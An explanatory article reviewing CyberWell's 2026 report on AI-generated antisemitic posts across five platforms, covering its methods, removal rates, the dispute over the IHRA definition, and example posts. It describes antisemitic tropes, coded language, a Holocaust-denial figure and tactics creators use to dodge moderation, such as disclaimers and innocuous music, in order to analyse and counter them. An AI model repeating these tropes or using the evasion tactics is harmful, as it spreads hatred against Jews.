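# CyberWell's 2026 report on AI-generated antisemitic content on social media

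## What did CyberWell publish, and who is CyberWell?

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) is a 48-page report on anti-Jewish videos, images and songs that people made with artificial intelligence (AI) and posted on social media. CyberWell is a nonprofit organisation in Tel Aviv that monitors the large platforms for antisemitism (hostility to Jews) and presses them to remove it. The report is dated 17 May 2026 in *Reports*, CyberWell's online list of its publications, and a press release followed a day later.

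The evidence consists of 307 posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, dating from January 2025 to February 2026. Nearly all of them (98.4%) dated from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell takes as a sign of a sharp rise. CyberWell's analysts judged all of the posts to be AI-generated, and antisemitic under the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Together they drew a little over 30 million views and more than 2.8 million likes, comments and shares. Almost four in five appeared on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. A third (33.2%) portrayed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, 21.5% mocked, denied or justified the Holocaust, and 21.2% celebrated or urged violence against Jews in response to some event in the news. A post could fall into more than one of these groups. By the time CyberWell checked, 63.5% of the posts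 were gone, often after reaching a large audience.

After discussing the posts, CyberWell uses the second half of the report to compare what the platforms and AI companies forbid, and how the European Union, Australia and the United States approach AI. The report ends with thirteen recommendations.

CyberWell presents its research as filling a gap. Earlier researchers, it argues, mostly studied AI systems on their own, asking what prejudices the training data contain, how easily users get round a model's safeguards and how well automated moderation recognises an insult. Few followed the output onto social media to see how the platforms dealt with it. This description is largely fair, but some related work did exist. CyberWell itself cites a 2025 investigation by the nonprofit AI Forensics into accounts that use AI images to game TikTok and Instagram, as well as academic work on coded antisemitic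 language that includes AI-generated material. CyberWell's research is new in combining a focus on antisemitism, coverage of five platforms and a check on whether content was removed. In its press release CyberWell (2026) calls the research "first of its kind", a stronger claim than it makes in the report.

### How a generated video goes up, and how it comes down

People make these posts with generators, AI models that produce a new image, video or song from a written request called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of images, videos or recordings paired with descriptions, so that the models learn which sights and sounds go with which words. Most image and video generators start with random noise and refine it in many small steps, each bringing the result closer to the prompt. Some also accept a photograph as a starting point. In one of CyberWell's examples,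 an X user took a campaign picture of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, at a meal with Orthodox Jewish men and used an AI tool to turn it into a video restaging a medieval libel against Jews.

Four AI generators come up repeatedly in the report. Sora was OpenAI's video generator, and Veo is the video generator from Google, which also owns YouTube. Suno produces complete songs, including vocals. Grok Imagine makes images and short videos and comes from the same group of companies as X.

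None of these tools requires a camera, a band or any editing skill, and CyberWell stresses this change most. During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, a song celebrating the destruction in Tel Aviv spread across all the major platforms. A single creator had made it with Suno.

OpenAI has discontinued Sora, and CyberWell has given two accounts of why. Its report attributes the closure to a broader business decision by OpenAI. In its press release, CyberWell writes that OpenAI shut the tool down "following widespread misuse", and draws a lesson about how hard such abuse is to prevent. Swindle's *Antisemitic AI Videos Target Children With Disney-Pixar Style to Push Holocaust Denial*, published in the Jewish newspaper The Algemeiner, dates the announcement to 24 March 2026 and says OpenAI reportedly wanted to free computing power for training new models. The report and the article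 therefore both give a commercial reason, and CyberWell offers no evidence for the press release's claim that misuse led to the closure.

Once a user downloads a clip, they or anyone who copies it can post it anywhere. The AI company then has little control over it, and it is up to the platform where it appears to deal with it. CyberWell found at least three TikTok accounts sharing videos with the same Sora watermark, which shows the tool's name and the creator's handle.

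Platforms find posts that break their rules mainly through their own software and user reports. The software scans uploads for known material and for suspicious words, images or sounds. When a user reports a post, it enters a queue, where software or a human reviewer, often a contractor's employee, compares it with the platform's rules. The reviewer can leave the post alone, delete it or limit its reach. TikTok keeps some demeaning material up but bars it from the feed of recommended videos, and X often limits how many people see a post instead of removing it. Users also delete their own posts, so an outsider who finds a dead link usually cannot tell who removed the post.

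Social media moderation relies heavily on users to report antisemitic content. In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Combating online antisemitism requires shift in strategy, CyberWell CEO says*, CyberWell's founder and CEO, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, cited an American Jewish Committee survey in which only one in three Jews who encountered antisemitism online reported it. She objected that rules meant to protect a minority should not depend on that minority to enforce them.

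Trusted flaggers are one answer to this weakness. The term covers outside organisations whose reports a platform handles through a priority channel, on the theory that specialists make fewer mistakes than the general public and know the codes that a reviewer might miss. A flagger does not delete anything; the platform still decides. (European Union law uses the same term for a status that national regulators award. CyberWell describes an arrangement with companies.)

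### CyberWell's work, and its several roles

CyberWell began monitoring in May 2022. Cohen Montemayor, an American-born lawyer, had moved to Israel as a teenager, served in the army, and then worked as a business intelligence consultant, researching extremist movements in the United States. According to CyberWell's *Pioneering Ethical Tech Database Tracks Online Antisemitism in Real Time* (2022), the idea came from a veteran of Israeli military intelligence who suggested that she use those skills against antisemitism online.

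CyberWell's working method has changed little since then. *The State of Online Antisemitism 2022* (2023) describes how software collects posts that are likely to be antisemitic. One analyst then classifies each post under the IHRA definition, and a second decides whether it breaks the platform's own rules. CyberWell reports the violations to the platform, enters the posts in a public database and tracks how long they stay up. It calls this the first open database of its kind. By the end of 2022, CyberWell had vetted 3,320 posts, and more than 100,000 others were waiting for review. It began regularly monitoring AI-generated material after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

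In the 2026 report, CyberWell describes itself as a trusted partner and flagger for Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok and YouTube. CyberWell's *Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, Adv* (2026), a biography of the founder, describes it more broadly as a trusted partner of "all major social media platforms". The narrower list is safer to rely on because a November 2026 news release repeats it and neither includes X. These are all CyberWell's own statements, but a Facebook policy manager gave some outside support for the relationship with Meta when he told a committee of the Israeli parliament in June 2023 that he had met Cohen Montemayor the week before to exchange information.

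Besides passing on links to its partner platforms, CyberWell supplies them with data, alerts and AI tools, and tries to shape their rules. It has published five sets of recommendations to Meta's Oversight Board, the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, and in October 2026 it sent the Board a further comment on the use of AI in moderation. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* reports that in this comment Cohen Montemayor called expert input "crucial" to making such systems work against particular kinds of hate. Two recommendations in the May report name CyberWell as the sort of expert that platforms and AI companies should work with, and CyberWell also says in the report that it is building tests for antisemitic output from AI models.

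So the same organisation reports posts to the platforms, advises them on what to forbid, publishes their removal rates, and recommends more of the kind of help it provides. A group that reports thousands of posts can see what happens to them, and much of what outsiders know about enforcement comes from groups like this. But these overlapping roles affect what the removal rates mean. Going by the press release, the rates show what happened after someone reported the posts to the platforms. They are weak evidence of how platforms treat posts that nobody reports, or that only ordinary users report.

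An older dataset gives an idea of how much this can matter. In late 2022 CyberWell gathered more than 1,200 antisemitic tweets for a coalition that wanted Twitter to adopt the IHRA definition. Twitter had removed 21% of them before CyberWell reported them, and the removal rate stood at 35% afterwards. Some of the increase may be due to the passage of time, but the reports probably had some effect. This also complicates any ranking of platforms in the 2026 report, because three of the companies are declared partners of CyberWell and X is not. Partnership cannot fully explain the differences between platforms, however, because YouTube is also a partner and removed little.

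CyberWell also treats rising removal rates as a measure of its own success. In its November release, CyberWell says it helped platforms more than double their average removal rate, from about 20% in 2022 to over 50%. It also puts the rate in its AI study at more than 67%, but the study's figure is 63.5%. The higher number may come from the report's figure for Meta alone, which is 67%.

### The dispute over its independence

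CyberWell calls itself independent, but the journalists Lee Fang and Jack Poulson disputed this in 2024. They first mentioned CyberWell in an investigation with the Guardian into an Israeli government campaign to influence debate in the United States, then made their case at length in Fang's *Pro-Israel Group Censoring Social Media Led by Former Israeli Intelligence Officers*. Their account also centres on Voices of Israel, a joint venture that Israel's Ministry of Strategic Affairs set up under another name some years earlier to campaign for the country abroad.

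CyberWell's own documents support much of what Fang and Poulson reported. Its 2022 annual report names Sagi Balasha, the first chief executive of the body that became Voices of Israel, as chief financial officer. CyberWell's six advisers included Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence; Peter Lerner, an army spokesman; Zohar Gorgel, whom a since-deleted page on CyberWell's website identified as the intelligence veteran behind the founding idea; and two professors, Gunther Jikeli and Dina Porat. The report also records that CyberWell supplied data to Act-IL, an online campaign that Fang and Poulson say had close links to the Ministry of Strategic Affairs. The ministry also received analysis and consulting from research projects led by Cohen Montemayor, according to her speaker's biography for the Eradicate Hate Global Summit, a conference on extremism.

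The journalists drew other links from company records, LinkedIn pages and foundation donations. They found Lerner listed as a shareholder and director of Keshet David, the research arm of Voices of Israel. Cohen Montemayor's previous employer was a private intelligence firm whose head also ran Keshet David. In 2021 CyberWell and Keshet David shared a $30,000 donation through a foundation run by the wife of a CyberWell board member. The two organizations also had the same accountant, though this proves little because accountants have many clients.

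CyberWell responded through a public relations firm, in a statement to the Guardian, and asked for a correction. It said that it had received no "government funding whatsoever from any country" and that its leadership was neither affiliated with Voices of Israel nor paid by it. CyberWell had also taken down the web page about its staff, which Fang and Poulson treated as concealment. CyberWell replied that people on X had attacked its analysts by name after the story came out.

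Much of the denial and the evidence can both be true, because the denial concerns money and present affiliation, while the evidence concerns careers, advisers and shared work. Lee Fang documents no government payments to CyberWell, and the one donation he describes came through a private foundation from a donor he does not name. Lerner is the hardest case for CyberWell because, on the journalists' evidence, he advised it while holding a post in the Voices network, though whether an adviser belongs to the "leadership" is a matter of definition. Fang's description of CyberWell as a "de facto spin-out" of a covert government intelligence effort is an inference from overlapping people, as is any suggestion that the state directs CyberWell's work. The article's headline also goes further than its text, which does not show that Cohen Montemayor was ever an intelligence officer.

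The dispute dates from 2024, before any of the 307 posts went up, and doesn't concern the view counts or the number of dead links. It could matter to the decision to call a post antisemitic, especially when the subject is Israel. Part of Fang's complaint was that CyberWell sought the removal of legitimate speech about the war in Gaza, including posts that disputed a false story about the killing of dozens of babies on 7 October. Most readers would call a cartoon that makes fun of the gas chambers antisemitic, whoever advises CyberWell. A less clear case is a running joke in the dataset in which a Jewish character claims groceries, a watch or the Moon because they "were promised" to his people 3,000 years ago. CyberWell reads it as an old slur about greed and as an attack on the Jewish connection to the land of Israel. Someone with other politics might see some versions as satire of a territorial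 claim. The larger the share of such posts in the dataset, the more its totals depend on CyberWell's judgement.

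## How did CyberWell decide that a post was antisemitic and made with AI?

CyberWell's explanation of how it selected and classified the 307 posts is under two pages long. Readers can follow the steps, but the explanation lacks the detail they would need to repeat them.

### From keywords to a confirmed post

CyberWell first searched for keywords that tend to accompany antisemitic posts and used a specialised dictionary to classify the results. It also used "AI-powered detection tools", but it does not name them or explain whether they searched for antisemitism, traces of AI, or both. A keyword search can find a video only through attached text, such as a caption, hashtag or transcript, so a wordless cartoon with a harmless title was less likely to turn up than one with a slur in its caption.

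Analysts trained in antisemitism, linguistics and platform rules then checked each candidate post against both the IHRA definition of antisemitism and the platform's rules. CyberWell says in its *Policy Guidelines* that it relies on the IHRA definition because it believes the platforms' rules miss modern forms of antisemitism. A post can therefore belong in the dataset even if the platform's rules allowed it.

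CyberWell does not report how many of the 307 posts broke platform rules. *The State of Antisemitism on Twitter* (2022), CyberWell's data sheet on the antisemitic tweets it collected that year, reports that 84% of them did.

The sheet also gives a rare indication of how many flagged posts human reviewers reject. Software had flagged 40,000 tweets as likely to be antisemitic. Analysts reviewed a sample of 2,810 and confirmed 1,079 of them, about 38%, as antisemitic (elsewhere CyberWell gives the total as more than 1,200). For the AI study, CyberWell gives only the final number, 307, so outsiders can't tell how many candidates its analysts rejected.

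### What the IHRA definition covers

The IHRA's member states adopted the definition in Bucharest in May 2016 and called it "non-legally binding". Its core sentence describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" (IHRA, 2016). A second sentence adds that the targets can be Jews or non-Jews, their property, or Jewish institutions. These two sentences are too vague to sort posts with, so in practice sorting relies on the eleven examples that follow them.

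Four of the examples matter most for AI-generated posts. Example 1 covers calling for, aiding or justifying violence against Jews "in the name of a radical ideology or an extremist view of religion". Example 2 covers false, demonising or stereotyped claims about Jews as such or about their collective power, especially the myth that they secretly run the world, the media or the banks. Example 4 covers denying the Holocaust, including its scale, its methods (such as the gas chambers) or the intent behind it. Example 5 covers the accusation that the Jewish people or the Israeli state made up the Holocaust or overstated its scale.

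CyberWell classified 75.6% of the posts under the stereotype example and 33.2% under the violence example, which works out to about 232 and 102 posts. At least 27 posts must fall under both, since the shares add up to more than 100%. Ten of the eleven examples occur in the dataset, but CyberWell does not identify the missing one or give shares for the other eight.

Applying the examples takes more interpretation than a reader might assume from the percentages. CyberWell's shorthand for example 1 is "calls for or justification of violence against Jews", which omits the condition that the violence be in the name of a radical ideology or religious extremism. A teenager who posts a violent cartoon to shock people may have no ideology, so the post could fit the shorthand but not the full example.

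Holocaust mockery raises a similar difficulty. A cheerful fake film trailer set in a concentration camp can mock the Holocaust without denying it or accusing anyone of exaggerating it, and none of the IHRA's eleven examples mentions mockery. CyberWell covers such posts with its own category, "Holocaust hate speech", which includes trivialisation and abuse as well as denial. In both cases, its reading is broader than the IHRA's wording but not unreasonable, since the IHRA says that the examples "could" apply, depending on the overall context, and that the list is not complete.

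### Two categories of CyberWell's own

CyberWell adds two categories to the IHRA's eleven examples. One is the denial of violent events against Jews or Israelis. The other is the claim that Jews or Israelis stage attacks on themselves, which CyberWell calls "conspiratorial self-victimization". According to CyberWell's *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025*, people who make this claim usually allege a political or financial motive, and CyberWell has found the claim made about 11 violent incidents. For example, after the December 2025 shooting at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney, a Facebook user posted an AI-generated picture of a wounded survivor smiling while a woman painted blood on his face.

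The categories come from CyberWell's *Denial and Conspiratorial Self-Victimization in Antisemitic Discourse*, a study of 308 posts. That study still had four categories, with separate ones for Jews and Israelis. In it, CyberWell argues that the IHRA definition leaves a gap. Examples 4 and 5 deal only with the Holocaust. Example 3 deals with blaming Jews as a people for wrongs committed by one Jewish person or group, or even by non-Jews, and CyberWell reads it as covering harm to others, not attacks in which Jews are the victims.

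The IHRA definition covers the staging claim better than CyberWell suggests. The claim that Jews wound or kill their own people to win sympathy is a demonising allegation about Jews as a group, which example 2 of the definition already covers. The Jerusalem Post reported that CyberWell acknowledged its categories can overlap with the IHRA's.

The denial category is broader. CyberWell's example is a TikTok speaker who objected to the word "pogrom" for the attacks on Israeli football fans in Amsterdam in November 2024, called the events a hooligan fight and spoke of violence by Israelis. The speaker was partly arguing about how to describe a riot, though the account may be wrong or callous. CyberWell does not report how many of the 307 posts fall into either added category, or whether any post was included for that reason alone.

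### The dispute over the definition

The IHRA definition was first written to solve a record-keeping problem. In 2003 and 2004 a European Union monitoring centre sent questionnaires to Jewish communities and monitoring groups, and the replies showed that they had no shared understanding of present-day antisemitism. In The Jerusalem Post's *IHRA antisemitism definition co-author on its origins, purpose*, Michael Whine, one of the drafters, recalls that respondents were sure "Death to Israel" painted on a synagogue was antisemitic, but did not know what to call the same words on a wall around the corner. The drafters wrote the definition to settle such cases, and the IHRA adopted it about a decade later.

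The IHRA definition is now used for much more than record-keeping. The newspaper counts 48 countries that have adopted or endorsed it, and Italy's parliament voted in November 2026 to write it into national law. *Global adoptions of IHRA Jew-hatred definition surged 97% in 2025, report finds* (Bandler, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, who sees it gaining recognition as a "global gold standard". The American Jewish Committee's *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* argues more modestly that governments show they understand the threat by adopting the definition, and that this is the first step in dealing with it.

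Defenders also argue that the Israel examples are needed because hostility to "Zionists" is often directed at Jews. The Combat Antisemitism Movement (2026) testified in San Diego that men in San Jose had just been beaten up for speaking Hebrew, regardless of their politics. It rejected the charge of censorship, saying the definition "does not silence, prohibit, or punish speech" and only describes antisemitism.

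The best-known critic is Kenneth Stern, an American lawyer who worked on the 2004 text for the American Jewish Committee and now directs the Bard Center for the Study of Hate. Stern (2025) told Canadian senators that he and his colleagues wrote it mainly to help data collectors compare antisemitism across countries and over time. He argued that since 2010 its supporters have used it as a de facto "hate speech" code against statements about Israel, especially at universities. In a letter about the United Nations, Stern (2023) objected to the text's use as a "cheat sheet" for labelling opinions. His view has since hardened, and *'So Poisoned I Wouldn't Use It'* (Brown, 2026) reports his warning that if English schools adopted the text, it would let people "hunt" teachers.

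Stern calls himself the lead drafter. Whine and two other co-authors disputed this in a 2021 open letter, describing his role as "vitally important but limited". That weakens any claim that he speaks for all the drafters, but Whine and Stern agree on the original purpose.

CyberWell uses the definition to count posts and sort them by type, which is what Stern says it was for. It also uses the definition when it reports posts to platforms for removal. This moves towards the use he opposes, although CyberWell's separate check against platform rules is a real safeguard. CyberWell went further in *The State of Antisemitism on Twitter*, the web text that accompanied the 2022 data, where it backed the call for Twitter to make the definition part of its hate speech policy. None of the thirteen recommendations in the AI report repeats that call.

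Stern explains that the Israel examples are included because certain statements about Israel correlate with the level of antisemitism in a society. That correlation can justify counting such statements in a survey, where a few doubtful cases do little harm as long as everyone counts the same way. But it cannot show that any particular statement is antisemitic, which is what a moderator has to decide when considering whether to remove a post.

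Two groups of critics have written alternatives to the IHRA definition. One is *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), which Seth Anziska, Aleida Assmann, Alon Confino and colleagues coordinated and more than 400 scholars have signed. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". The signatories object that the IHRA text is unclear and that seven of its eleven examples concern Israel, so they also list views and actions that are not antisemitic on their face, such as opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism, boycotting Israel, or comparing it to apartheid South Africa. NGO Monitor's *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* attacks the declaration and defends the IHRA's attention to Israel, arguing that a newer, anti-Zionist antisemitism draws on the language and images of Soviet propaganda.

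The other alternative is *The Nexus Document*, from the Nexus Project, an American task force now affiliated with Stern's centre at Bard. It too protects harsh criticism of Israel, but gives more detail about when such criticism turns into an attack on Jews.

Replacing the IHRA definition with one of these would not by itself satisfy Stern. The Jerusalem Declaration says that it should not be used in a hate speech code either.

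### Two hard cases

The song celebrating the destruction in Tel Aviv is a good test of the three definitions because it is about both a war and a people. It presents the damage from Iranian missiles as punishment for evil deeds. If the lyrics had stopped there, the definitions might have led to different verdicts. Cheering the bombardment of a city is cruel, but people do it in many wars, and the target here would be an enemy state and its inhabitants. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, the verdict would depend on context, since its signatories accept that hostility to Israel can come from hatred of Jews or from anger at what the state has done.

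But another line addresses Jews by name and says that nobody expected decent behaviour from them. With that line, the song generalises about Jews, blames them collectively for Israel's conduct and justifies their deaths. It fits IHRA examples 1, 2 and 11 (collective responsibility for Israel's actions), though it meets the ideological condition in example 1 only on a generous reading. The Jerusalem Declaration condemns both sweeping negative generalisations about Jews and holding them responsible for Israel's conduct. The Nexus Document condemns presenting all Jews as guilty of Israel's actions, and hostility that recklessly provokes violence against Jews with ties to Israel. CyberWell's verdict on the full song therefore does not depend on which of these definitions it uses.

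CyberWell writes that the song accounts for "a significant share" of the dataset but doesn't give a number. Some of the videos that use it might be harder to classify as antisemitic, because short clips often include only a few seconds of a track and may leave out the line about Jews. CyberWell does not explain whether its analysts treated clips without that line differently.

The second case is an AI-generated audio clip that blames Israel for the attacks of 11 September 2001. TikTok users paired it with footage from Minecraft, Roblox and other games. The clip accuses Israel rather than Jews, and conspiracy theorists have also accused other governments of the attacks, including the American one. IHRA example 2 (allegations about Jews) and example 3 (blaming Jews for the acts of others) don't apply if read literally. An analyst can apply them only by treating Israel as a stand-in for Jews.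 The IHRA text permits this when someone targets Israel "conceived as a Jewish collectivity", and example 9 covers the use of classic antisemitic images to describe Israel.

The rival definitions lead to much the same conclusion, and the Nexus Document does so more directly. It counts it as antisemitic to portray Israel as part of a sinister world conspiracy, or to blame the world's suffering indiscriminately on its hidden hand. The Jerusalem Declaration states more cautiously that grossly exaggerating Israel's influence "can be" a coded way of stigmatising Jews. It protects evidence-based criticism, but no evidence supports the accusation about 11 September. All three definitions thus give CyberWell good grounds for calling the claim antisemitic. They are less help in judging a post by a child who added a catchy sound to a game video without thinking about the words.

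CyberWell reports that nearly 60,000 TikTok videos used the audio clip and that the first 50 alone drew more than 50 million views. This figure is not comparable with the roughly 30 million views of the whole dataset. A footnote explains that the dataset includes only some individual videos that use the audio, not the audio itself.

### How many posts does the dispute affect?

Several of the IHRA's examples about Israel have close counterparts in the Jerusalem Declaration: applying classic antisemitic images to Israel, questioning Jews' loyalty to their own countries, and holding Jews responsible for Israel's actions. The two definitions disagree mainly on example 7 (denying Jews self-determination, for instance by calling the state of Israel a racist project), example 8 (double standards) and example 10 (comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis).

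About three-quarters of the posts fall under example 2, which covers stereotypes, and all sides agree that most of what it describes is antisemitic. The Jerusalem Declaration also lists caricatures with big noses, claims that Jews are inherently stingy and fantasies of secret Jewish control. By calculation, at most about 75 posts (24.4%) fall outside example 2. Some of those must involve Holocaust denial or calls for violence, which all sides also condemn.

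The share of disputed posts could still be higher than 24.4%. Analysts could have applied example 2 to posts that are really about Israel, as they may have done with some versions of the "promised 3,000 years ago" meme. CyberWell's guidelines also count comparisons between Israel and the Nazis as Holocaust hate speech, so a few disputed posts could be in that category too. Nobody can calculate the exact overlap without shares for the other examples. A different definition would probably remove a minority of the posts, and the main finding that old stereotypes dominate would still hold.

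### How CyberWell recognised AI material

To decide whether AI had made a post, the analysts looked for several kinds of evidence:

- a label from the platform or a disclosure by the user
- a watermark from an AI tool or a known creator of AI material
- visible signs that the pictures were synthetic
- captions or reposts that identified the material as AI-generated

When a post had no watermark, CyberWell compared it with what users had disclosed about it. CyberWell does not explain how many signs it required or which one took priority when they conflicted.

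These signs differ in strength. A tool's watermark is good evidence, though people can crop it out or copy it onto something else. A caption is weaker evidence, because users add tags such as "#ai" to attract viewers as well as to inform them. Spotting visible flaws, such as garbled lettering or hands with too many fingers, depends on the viewer's judgment, and these flaws become rarer as generators improve. Posts made with filters or conventional animation can also look AI-generated, so some could be in the dataset by mistake.

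Missed posts are probably the bigger problem. The method works best on material that is clearly AI-made, such as a cartoon trailer with a Sora watermark or a video that TikTok has labelled, and worst on a realistic clip that someone has cropped, stripped of its label and posted as genuine. AI-written text and cloned voices are also hard to recognise without a disclosure. The dataset may therefore contain too many obvious jokes and too few convincing fakes, and its mix of platforms may partly reflect which ones label AI material most often.

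AI's contribution also varies from post to post. One YouTube video in the report sets the Tel Aviv song to pictures of wartime destruction, and CyberWell identifies only the song as AI-generated. An Instagram video about wildfires in Patagonia combines AI-generated scenes with real footage of a man, allegedly an Israeli, starting a fire. In a Facebook comment about Venezuela, an AI tool made the picture of Donald Trump, but much of the antisemitic message is in the caption. CyberWell counts all three posts as "AI-generated", which is reasonable for a study of how people use the tools. But the label doesn't show that an AI model produced the hateful part of a given post, or that the post would not have existed without one.

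### What outsiders cannot check

CyberWell does not report how often its analysts agreed on whether a post was antisemitic or made with AI. When classification calls for judgement, researchers normally have two people label the same items independently and report how often they agree, corrected for chance agreement. In CyberWell's 2022 process, two analysts handled each post but had different tasks, so neither needed to check the other's decision. CyberWell also does not estimate how often its analysts wrongly included a post, or how many suitable posts its search missed.

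A full list of the posts would let others repeat the classification. The 2022 data sheet linked to one, but the AI report doesn't include one. It describes and links to just over twenty posts, which works out to about 7% of the total, and some of these may be background examples from outside the dataset. CyberWell chose them to make its points, so readers can learn little from them about the borderline cases. There is an argument against publishing links to hateful videos, but CyberWell could have given vetted researchers access or published its labels without the links.

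The posts are also largely in English. CyberWell began by monitoring English, French and Arabic, and says it found a lower prevalence of AI-generated antisemitism in French and Arabic. It may also have been worse at finding it in those languages. *Rise of Online Antisemitism in Arabic Six Months Post October 7* (2025), a study from George Washington University's Program on Extremism with co-authors from CyberWell, acknowledges that the IHRA definition can be hard to apply because antisemitism takes different forms in different languages and cultures. A keyword list that works well on American jokes may miss Arabic or French ones, and CyberWell publishes nothing to show whether its searches were equally thorough in all three languages.

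## What do the posts show?

CyberWell sorted the posts by narrative as well as by IHRA example. The percentages work out to about 102 posts in the greed narrative (33.2%), 66 in Holocaust-related hate speech (21.5%) and 65 in violent rhetoric in response to events (21.2%). About 74 posts belong to none of these groups, or more if the groups overlap, and CyberWell gives no figures for what those posts contain.

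Greed is the most common narrative but makes up less than half of the stereotyping. About 232 posts fall under the IHRA's stereotype example, so at least 130 of them use some other stereotype, such as secret power or a comparison with animals. About 102 posts call for or justify violence, but only about 65 posts respond to a news event, so at least 37 endorse violence without responding to one. One of these is probably an Instagram post showing an AI-generated scene in which a gunman with a swastika on his weapon kills a group of visibly Jewish men, women and children.

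Within the Holocaust group, mockery is more common than outright denial. Much of it uses coded language, meaning words, emojis or images that insiders understand as hateful. A juice box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". References to six million pizzas or cookies ridicule the number of victims. Deniers also often claim that the true death toll was 271,000. *Amplifying Antisemitism* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an extremism research group, traces this number to a document that counted death certificates from only some of the camps. Many victims never had a certificate.

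CyberWell found the greed and violence narratives most often on TikTok, and the Holocaust narrative most often on Meta's platforms. TikTok and Meta each supplied a little over a third of the dataset, so the difference is probably not just due to how many posts came from each. But without counts for each narrative, readers can't tell whether the difference is large or only a handful of posts.

### Old images in a new medium

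The greed stereotype goes back to medieval Europe, where Christian rulers shut Jews out of many trades and the Church restricted lending at interest among Christians. Some Jews became moneylenders, and the resentment this caused outlasted these restrictions. The best-known online version of the stereotype is the "Happy Merchant", a cartoon of a Jewish man with a huge nose rubbing his hands together. In one of CyberWell's examples, an X user animated this drawing with Grok Imagine and added a caption in the style of a cryptocurrency promotion.

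Blood libel is the medieval false accusation that Jews murder Christian children and use their blood in religious rituals. The video made from Zohran Mamdani's campaign photograph revives the libel by showing a crying child serving the laughing diners a pitcher of blood. An AI tool let the user attach the libel to recognisable people at a real event, which a drawing could do only crudely.

Comparing Jews to animals also has a long history, and CyberWell notes that propagandists did so during the Second World War to justify persecution and genocide. One TikTok video shows a squirrel in a black hat and sidelocks (the long curls that some Orthodox men wear) stealing a bag of money from a bank. Without the costume, the squirrel could pass for a harmless cartoon. Another video dresses up a louse, which is more menacing because calling people parasites implies that someone should get rid of them.

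Many of these videos use the folk song "Hava Nagila". CyberWell's *The Weaponization of Jewish Culture* calls such music a "trojan horse" that draws viewers in and helps a post avoid detection. ISD, too, treats the song as a code that moderators often overlook. The song also signals within a second or two that a character is supposed to be Jewish. People play it innocently, at weddings for example, so a platform can't treat its presence as a violation.

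These tactics predate the video generators of 2025. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, documented AI-generated hate memes with children's cartoon characters. Users of the message board 4chan were also using AI tools at the time to hide the Happy Merchant inside other pictures as an optical illusion. New disguises have appeared since the report. TheJ.ca's *CyberWell Warns Japanese Folklore Imagery Is Being Weaponized To Spread Antisemitism* (2026) describes posts that use the tengu, a long-nosed creature from Japanese folklore, to demonise Jews.

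### Borrowed formats

Fake film trailers are the most distinctive format in the dataset. One YouTube user used Sora to make a trailer for a Disney-Pixar-style film set in a concentration camp, with Hitler as a light-hearted character and a group of Jewish child prisoners attempting a dramatic escape. CyberWell objects that this turns an atrocity into entertainment. That alone would not make the trailer antisemitic, since *Life Is Beautiful* and *Jojo Rabbit* also put children and comedy close to the Holocaust. It depends on whom the comedy mocks. There is little doubt that a second trailer, on TikTok, mocks the victims. Hitler is its playful hero, he kills the people around him, and the video advertises the poison gas as merchandise.

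The TikTok trailer also borrows from video games, with outfits and "back bling", Fortnite's name for decorative backpacks. Other gaming posts combine ordinary game footage with the 11 September audio, using a TikTok feature that lets users attach one video's soundtrack to another. Nothing in the picture is hateful, so a moderator who watches without sound will see only a game. The same creators also reused the audio in several songs, so removing one version leaves the others in circulation.

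One Instagram account produced many of the invented news segments. It supplied 5.54% of the dataset, which works out to 17 posts. In its best-known video, which drew about 162,300 likes, AI-generated presenters of a fake American breakfast show ask pizza workers how long they would need to bake six million pizzas. The question is meant to make the Holocaust seem physically impossible, but the capacity of the ovens did not limit the killing. The Nazis shot a large share of their victims and burned many bodies in the open. The account's profile links to a shop selling antisemitic merchandise, so its owner can profit from the attention.

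CyberWell discusses this video as an example of antisemitism disguised as neutral or factual content. But few viewers are likely to have mistaken it for a real broadcast, and the solemn news format is part of the joke. The same creator's video about the Patagonia wildfires is more deceptive, because viewers who recognise its real footage may then believe the accusation in the AI-generated scenes.

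A Facebook user posted the fabricated picture of the Bondi Beach survivor with painted-on blood as evidence that the attack was staged. The user added a screenshot intended to cast doubt on whether AI had made the picture, and a caption accusing Jews of exploiting the tragedy. People who claim that victims faked an attack used to depend on misreading details in real photographs, such as a strange shadow or a missing bloodstain. Now they can use an image generator to make a picture of the staging itself. Realism matters more here than in the other examples CyberWell describes, because the accusation depends on people believing the picture is real.

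### Disclaimers

Several posts carry a tag such as "#satire" or "#darkhumor", or the phrase "for educational purposes". CyberWell argues that users add these disclaimers to hide their intent and make removal less likely. The argument is strongest for "educational purposes", because platforms often make exceptions for educational content and a cartoon about gas chambers has no educational value.

The evidence is weaker for the humour tags. One of CyberWell's two main examples is a YouTube video whose title includes "#funny", next to "#viral" and the name of the AI tool. The other is an Instagram post portraying Jews as greedy, with a string of comedy hashtags. People add such tags to help others find their posts, and many of them presumably do think the posts are funny. A tag can both attract viewers and provide an excuse, but the tag alone does not show which its author intended.

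CyberWell does not publish a comparison of removal rates for similar posts with and without a disclaimer, which could show whether disclaimers help keep posts online. CyberWell's *Antisemitism as Gym Humor* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports that platforms were reluctant to act against one popular meme because its makers presented it as humour, though in that case the joking tone of the videos probably mattered more than any hashtag.

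### The "promised 3,000 years ago" meme

That meme is the only trend whose development CyberWell traces step by step. The phrase refers to the biblical promise of the land of Israel to the Jewish people. According to The Forward's *How the phrase ‘It was promised to them 3,000 years ago’*, it comes from debates over the Jewish claim to the land, where critics used it to mock the idea of settling a modern dispute by scripture. During the war in Gaza, people posted it under videos of Israeli soldiers or of Zionists explaining their views. Then it spread to almost anything involving Jews, including a joke about taking shampoo home from a hotel. By then, the newspaper argues, people mostly used it to imply that Jews are greedy and entitled.

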